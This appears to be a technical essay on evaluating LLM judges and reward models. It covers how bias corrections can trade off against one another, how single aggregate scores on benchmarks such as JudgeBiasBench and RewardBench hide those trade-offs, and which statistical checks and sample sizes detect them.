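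The image experiments can show this more clearly than most work on judges because the researchers controlled which shortcuts were present. For a comparable test of judges, researchers would build preference data in which length and confidence both predict the better answer and have a known correlation with each other. They would then correct for length and measure both biases before and after the correction. Published corrections of reward models rarely control the correlation between cues, so they can't confirm the mechanism even when a second bias grows.

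### Why the harm may be avoidable

None of these arguments shows that noise robustness and bias resistance are incompatible. The first theorem of Lamparth and colleagues concerns what testers can detect, and one of its four cases is a clean success. The retraining example has a simple solution. If the developer trains the judge on both cues and then sets the weight on length to zero, the weight on confidence stays at 0.2. In the example, that weight doubles only because the judge is trained to fit the ratings without length.

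In work on images, Yin and colleagues found that training on more varied alterations reduced the trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to other kinds of damage. Li, Evtimov and colleagues developed a method that handled several shortcuts without strengthening any of them. Judges might also benefit from training examples that vary several cues independently and include small edits that should change the verdict.

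Some trade-offs are provable, but only under particular conditions. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), as described by Lamparth and colleagues, proves one for an artificial dataset with one robust feature and many fragile ones. The robust feature alone can't predict every label, but all the features together come arbitrarily close. A classifier that ignores the fragile features must therefore be less accurate, however much data it has, because those features are informative. An ideal judge loses nothing by ignoring typos, but it may lose accuracy by ignoring length if length is the best available sign that an answer is complete.

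When a correction lowers quality, developers can check whether it removed useful information or was just too strong. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test while subtracting different fractions of the estimated bias. If some partial correction improves true quality over the uncorrected version, the full correction was too strong. If none does, they infer that the feature carried information the judge needed.

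Some conditions would also, in theory, let a reward model discard a bias and keep everything else. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and response, and that only some of these factors depend on a known irrelevant attribute, such as length. They prove that a model can recover all the information in the other factors if it reproduces the process that generated the text and if the attribute affects the factors that depend on it strongly enough. A reward model that uses only the recovered information can't be biased by length.

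The guarantee has a drawback that depends on how one classifies the factors. Anything that varies with length belongs to the first group, so if longer answers are more complete, completeness is removed too. The proof also assumes that the hidden factors determine the text and can all be recovered from it, which is hard to check for real language.

A second result covers biases that nobody has identified in advance. It assumes that several human raters have different tastes, and that each rater's ratings are a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors plus random noise. If every rater cares about all the relevant factors and no irrelevant factor influences every rater, the relevant factors are the ones all the raters share. A model can recover these factors under some further conditions on how much the factors and weights vary. If all the raters prefer longer answers, however, the method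 fails because a model can't use their ratings to distinguish length from quality.

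## How a single reliability score hides trade-offs

Suppose a developer tests a judge on typos and three biases, trains it on noisy text and tests it again. The failure rates below are invented.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 30% | 6% |
| Length | 20% | 32% |
| Authority | 20% | 24% |
| Position | 20% | 24% |
| Average | 22.5% | 21.5% |

The average improved by one point even though the judge got worse on three of the four tests. Its failure rate for typos fell by 24 points, which outweighed a combined rise of 20 points in the other three. A developer who looked only at the last row would conclude that noise training had made the judge slightly more reliable, and would have no reason to look for a trade-off.

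### Equal scores, different judges

In the JudgeBiasBench results, Zhou and colleagues report overall BSRs of 23.3% and 23.0% for two fine-tuned reward models, but the models' individual scores are very different.

| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | GRM-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38.2 | 21.4 |
| Authority | 6.3 | 12.4 |
| Attractive formatting | 35.2 | 50.2 |
| Assertiveness | 20.7 | 28.1 |
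| Sycophancy | 19.8 | 16.6 |
| Sentiment | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| Concreteness | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| Gender | 32.5 | 22.4 |
| Race | 39.3 | 20.3 |
| Overall | 23.3 | 23.0 |

A remark about race overturned almost twice as many correct verdicts from the Llama model as from GRM. Attractive formatting overturned half of GRM's correct verdicts. These figures show that a model can resist one bias better than another, but because they come from separate models, they don't show that reducing one bias makes another worse.

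Two prompted judges are just as close overall, o4-mini at 12.3% and Kimi-K2 at 12.4%. Length overturned 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts and 13.0% of Kimi-K2's, while position overturned 9.1% of o4-mini's and 25.4% of Kimi-K2's. Swapping the order of the answers can limit the damage from Kimi-K2's position bias but does not reduce o4-mini's preference for length.

### Weights that nobody chose

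JudgeBiasBench's overall score weights each bias by its number of test pairs, not by a judgment of how much the bias matters. Zhou and colleagues' quality filter left 291 pairs for length and 397 for sentiment. They did not apply the filter to the bandwagon, reflection and position sets, which kept all 500 pairs each. Those three biases therefore make up a third of a generative judge's score, while length makes up 6.5%.

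Weighting every category equally would change the order of the best judges. In the published ranking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (11.8%), o4-mini (12.3%) and Kimi (12.4%). With equal weights, Kimi moves up to second (11.9%), ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (12.1%) and o4-mini (13.3%). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but readers of rankings often act on differences of this size.

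*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses an unweighted average of its six domains, which is still a choice about how important each domain is. If its designers split one domain into two, that subject would count twice as much as any other.

The weights can determine whether a training method appears to work. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained two models with DPO, once on ordinary preference pairs and once on pairs in which a teacher model had rewritten the worse answers to carry various biases. The table gives their error rates on RewardBench in percent, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four categories.

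| Model | Training | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Published overall | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.2 | 35.7 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 3.6 | 44.2 | 16.1 | 22.9 | 20.6 | 21.7 |
| | Pairs with biases | 2.5 | 35.5 | 5.1 | 20.2 | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 4.4 | 46.0 | 22.2 | 13.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 6.4 | 49.5 | 21.8 | 17.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 |
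| | Pairs with biases | 3.6 | 48.4 | 18.1 | 15.4 | 20.3 | 21.4 |

After training on the pairs with biases, Mistral's overall error rate was a point lower than before any training, but its error rate on safety was 6.6 points higher. The overall rate hid the increase in safety errors because reasoning improved greatly. If the categories are weighted equally, the average error rate rises slightly, from 15.6% to 15.8%.

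The bias correction probably didn't cause the loss on safety, because training on ordinary pairs raised Mistral's safety error rate even further, to 22.9%. Compared with that control, adding the biases lowered the error rate in all four categories for both models. The harm seems to come from training on this preference data at all, which neither overall score shows. The error rates are reported without margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

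### Overall scores that cover different tests

JudgeBiasBench evaluates generative judges on all 12 of its tests and reward models on only nine, yet it lists "overall" scores for both in the same column. Selene-1-Mini, a fine-tuned generative judge, has an overall BSR of 23.9%, so it looks less biased than two of the reward models, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 (25.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 (26.6%).

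On the nine tests run on all three models, Selene's score is about 27.6%, worse than the other two. Its low scores for majority opinion, the "wait" phrase and position had brought its overall average down. On the shared tests, the Base model is more accurate than Selene and slightly less biased, so comparing the two doesn't support the claim Zhou and colleagues use it for, that a more accurate judge can also be more biased.

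### Changes that cancel out

Comparing accuracy before and after a cue hides changes that cancel out. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the cues turned 288 correct verdicts wrong and 243 wrong verdicts correct. Its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, although 531 of its 3,004 verdicts (17.7%) changed.

Signed scores for the same bias can cancel when averaged if the tests define that bias in opposite directions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that decide whether to interview job applicants. GPT-4.1 scored −0.030 on a test of how much it favoured men and +0.029 on a test of how much it favoured women. Both scores mean that it chose women about three percentage points more often, but their average is almost zero.

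People also average over several judges to cancel out their errors, but this works only if the judges make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran the same judge several times and took a majority vote. With Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. On that benchmark, the errors of repeated runs correlated at 0.94 or higher for the Qwen3 judges. Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) warn in *CARE* that averaging can amplify mistakes that judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

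### Accuracy as a substitute for robustness

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B are almost equally accurate on unaltered JudgeBiasBench pairs, at 83.1% and 83.0%, but their BSRs are 23.3% and 11.4%. Someone choosing between them on accuracy alone would miss this large difference in bias.

Yang and colleagues found a much closer link between accuracy and robustness. Across eight judges on LLMBar, accuracy had a correlation of −0.957 with the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped. Their judges ranged from very weak to strong, whereas the seven reward models on JudgeBiasBench differ by less than four points in accuracy, and the correlation between accuracy and BSR is only about −0.4. Accuracy may therefore help to rule out poor judges but be of little help in choosing the less biased of two good ones. Even MiniMax-M2.7, a strong judge in the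 LLMBar experiment, changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap.

A judge can also score well on accuracy while ignoring the responses it is meant to compare. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The annotators compared each pair on five criteria and could call a tie, which they did in 94.6% of the safety judgments. Always giving the most common human label yields an average accuracy of 66.0%, higher than 11 of the 12 judges tested. But nine of the judges beat that rule on macro-F1, which gives the three possible labels equal weight.

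Averaging over criteria also hides large differences. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 for overall quality was 48.1, close to the 49.1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge on average. For safety, GPT-4o-mini scored 18.6 and Gemini scored 46.1.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be biased

The largest study of the difference between consistency and correctness is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 prompted judges on three benchmarks. For 16 of the judges, they measured both test-retest reliability, which is how well a judge agrees with itself when it repeats an evaluation, and position bias, which they define as

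|P(A wins) − 0.5|,

where P(A wins) is the share of verdicts for the first answer when each pair appears in both orders. The maximum is 0.5.

Qwen 3 8B was strongly biased despite having the highest test-retest reliability of the 16 models (0.992). Its position bias was 0.192, which means that one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125, so reporting only reliability would make both models look excellent.

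A judge's written reasons can give the same false reassurance. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges can write reasons that support their verdicts even when those verdicts differ from people's preferences.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank depends heavily on the benchmark. They ranked judges by Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement with human labels for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

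Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but this one is 15 places by the published κ values.) MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. By the κ values, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

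Rank changes exaggerate some of these differences. All 21 judges are within 13.5 points of one another on MT-Bench, so a small change in κ can move a judge several places. Llama's fall reflects a real difference, however. Its κ on JudgeBench was 0.283, compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, and swapping the answers changed 25.3% of its verdicts there, up from 7.7% on MT-Bench.

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs but had a κ of only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but the chance rate they assume for MT-Bench, about one third, would still give a κ of 0.77. Ties probably account for much of the rest, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties and κ seems to include them.

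The same study found almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and about 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet that model strongly preferred padded answers in Soumik's controlled test. In ordinary pairs, a longer answer may also be better or worse for other reasons, which can offset a preference for length. The two studies also used different prompts, and Norman and colleagues caution against generalizing beyond their own.

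They recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge. Developers should correct agreement for chance, measure position bias by swapping the answers, repeat each evaluation at least three times and use at least two contrasting benchmarks. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, they should also confirm that position bias is below 0.10. These checks would flag Qwen 3 8B, but they don't test the effect of typos or any bias except position, so a judge that favoured confident answers could still pass.

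### Biases missing from the list

A profile covers only the biases that someone thought to test. Lai and colleagues built BiasScope to search for others. It works in a cycle:

1. A teacher model rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it carries a bias from a starting list of seven.
2. The judge under test compares the answers. When it chooses wrongly, it explains its choice and then elaborates on the explanation.
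3. The teacher reads the explanations, names possible new biases and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher adds each candidate bias to the worse answers in a second dataset. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

In at most four cycles, BiasScope validated between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven models, with the fewest in Qwen3-8B and the most in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These biases include preferences for unusual information and for answers that match the source text word for word. Adding the validated biases raised error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 points on average.

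The counts are probably too high, because any increase in the error rate validates a feature. A feature with no effect would pass about half the time by chance, and more often if the rewriting itself causes errors. The rewritten answers were also longer, which may explain some of the errors. On RewardBench, they raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but when Lai and colleagues cut them to about their original length, the rate was only 27.9%. Most of the increase disappeared with the extra text, although shortening an answer may also remove the bias.

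Some of the biases seem to affect much stronger models. The researchers used ten biases they had found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. They kept only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, had judged wrongly in both orders, so that figure doesn't show how often the biases would mislead GPT-4o in ordinary use.

Arcuschin and colleagues set a stricter standard for models that make decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the researchers create one version of an application with it and one without. They count a bias only if McNemar's test is significant after dividing the usual threshold by the number of features tested. The search found effects that earlier manual studies had not covered,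 such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish.

The method deliberately leaves out biases that a model openly cites in its reasoning, though a full profile of a judge should include them. Neither search is exhaustive. A model that suggests biases by reading examples could easily overlook a shortcut like the one Xu and Gao found, which relies on where the recorded reasoning stops in a log.

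### Reporting the whole profile

Researchers looking for a trade-off should report every noise and bias score before and after fine-tuning, and for a control copy, on the same pairs. Suppose both versions judged n pairs correctly before the cue. If b of those pairs mislead only the new version and c mislead only the old one, the failure rate has risen by D = (b − c)/n, with a 95% interval of approximately

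D ± 1.96 √(((b + c)/n − D²)/n).

With n = 200, b = 20 and c = 10, the rise is 5 points and the interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3, so the judge's bias may have increased a lot or not at all.

Testing many categories makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed in any of 12 independent categories, there is still a 46% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Holm's method reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. When Yang and colleagues applied it to 18 comparisons between successive versions of judges, only two improvements remained significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such corrections to every comparison, including those a user might not want to report.

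This kind of correction makes harm harder to detect, so a non-significant result after it shouldn't count as evidence of safety. "No significant increase in race bias" may only mean that there were too few pairs. To claim that tuning did no harm, a developer should set a tolerance in advance, such as 2 points, and show that the upper end of the interval is below that tolerance in every category.

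The results should report the worst category separately. In the invented example at the start, the highest failure rate rises from 30% to 32%, a problem the average hides. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict the quality of the models trained with them better than averages do. However, the worst of 12 noisy scores tends to look worse than it really is, especially when categories are small.

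A dominance check tests whether one judge is better than another in some categories and worse in none. If it is, no choice of non-negative weights can give it a worse overall score. Among the seven reward models on JudgeBiasBench, one model dominates the other in eight of the 21 pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B dominates five of the other six. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B fails to dominate an older Skywork model only because its sycophancy score is 0.1 points higher, so the check also needs a tolerance for small differences.

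When neither judge is better on every measure, the choice depends on what the judge is for. The two reward models with nearly equal scores are an example. If gender and race together receive half the weight, the Llama model scores 28.5% and GRM scores 22.7%. If they receive none, the ranking reverses, with the Llama model at 21.1% and GRM at 24.0%.

For reward models, the weights can reflect how much a mistake harms training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that plain accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, although some are harmless or even helpful to the model being trained. Its harm-weighted measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Whatever weights are used, the theorem of Lamparth and colleagues limits what any score from fixed answers can reveal about later training.

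### How many pairs a 5-point rise requires

The sample-size formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, shows how large a category must be to detect a trade-off. For results that are either right or wrong, it becomes

N = (z₁ + z₂)²(d − δ²)/δ²,

where δ is the change to detect and d is the share of pairs on which the two versions differ. For a 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the change, z₂ is 0.84.

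Suppose fine-tuning raises the failure rate for race cues from 20% to 25%, among pairs that both versions judged correctly before the cue. The new version fails on 10% of pairs that the old one got right, and the reverse happens on 5%, so d = 0.15. Then

N = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0025)/0.0025 ≈ 460.

If the researchers test 12 categories and divide the significance level by 12, z₁ rises to 2.87 and N rises to about 810. The table shows how much N depends on d.

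| Pairs on which the versions differ | One category | Twelve categories, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 540 |
| 15% | 460 | 810 |
| 30% | 930 | 1,640 |

These are only the pairs that both versions judged correctly without the cue. If they make up 65% of the total, a category needs about 710 pairs for the middle row, or 1,250 with the correction. The categories in JudgeBiasBench have between 291 and 500. With 300 pairs and d = 0.15, the smallest rise that researchers would detect 80% of the time is about 8 points, or 10 with the correction. Tests of a single category could therefore miss many trade-offs that matter in practice.

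Kotawala also warns against adapting calculators meant for independent samples. In one example, a common shortcut gives 515 items when the correct number is 1,028. Related items, such as those FABLE builds from the same scenario, further increase the number needed.

If a judge's verdicts vary between runs, repeating each item can make smaller differences detectable. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But adding pairs and repetitions only gives a more precise estimate of the difference between two particular models. To learn whether a training method usually causes a trade-off, researchers also have to train several copies of each model.

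### The case for a single score

A developer with a profile of scores by category still has to pick a judge. Picking between judges that do better in different categories implies that some failures matter more than others, and a weighted score at least makes those priorities explicit. A profile also makes it easy to advertise only the categories that improved.

Scores for small categories are also noisy. If a judge has a BSR of 20% and 200 correct verdicts in a category, the 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either way. With 3,200 correct verdicts across the whole benchmark, it extends about 1.4 points. A developer who compares judges on 12 small categories may choose one because of chance differences.

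Oh (2026), in *Position*, accepts that mean scores help people find good models but argues that they don't justify broad claims of superiority. He compared pairs of leading models on ten public benchmarks and checked whether the one with the higher mean won on more than 60% of tasks, led by a margin that wasn't tiny relative to the variation between tasks, and kept its lead with up to a fifth of the tasks removed. The higher-scoring model failed at least one of these checks in more than half of the comparisons. GRM's narrow lead over the Llama reward model is similarly fragile, since leaving out the race test alone reverses it.

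A developer can combine both approaches by setting a limit for each serious failure and then using a score with stated weights to rank the judges that pass. If race cues may overturn at most 25% of correct verdicts, GRM passes and the Llama model doesn't. If the limit is instead 40% for attractive formatting, the result is reversed.
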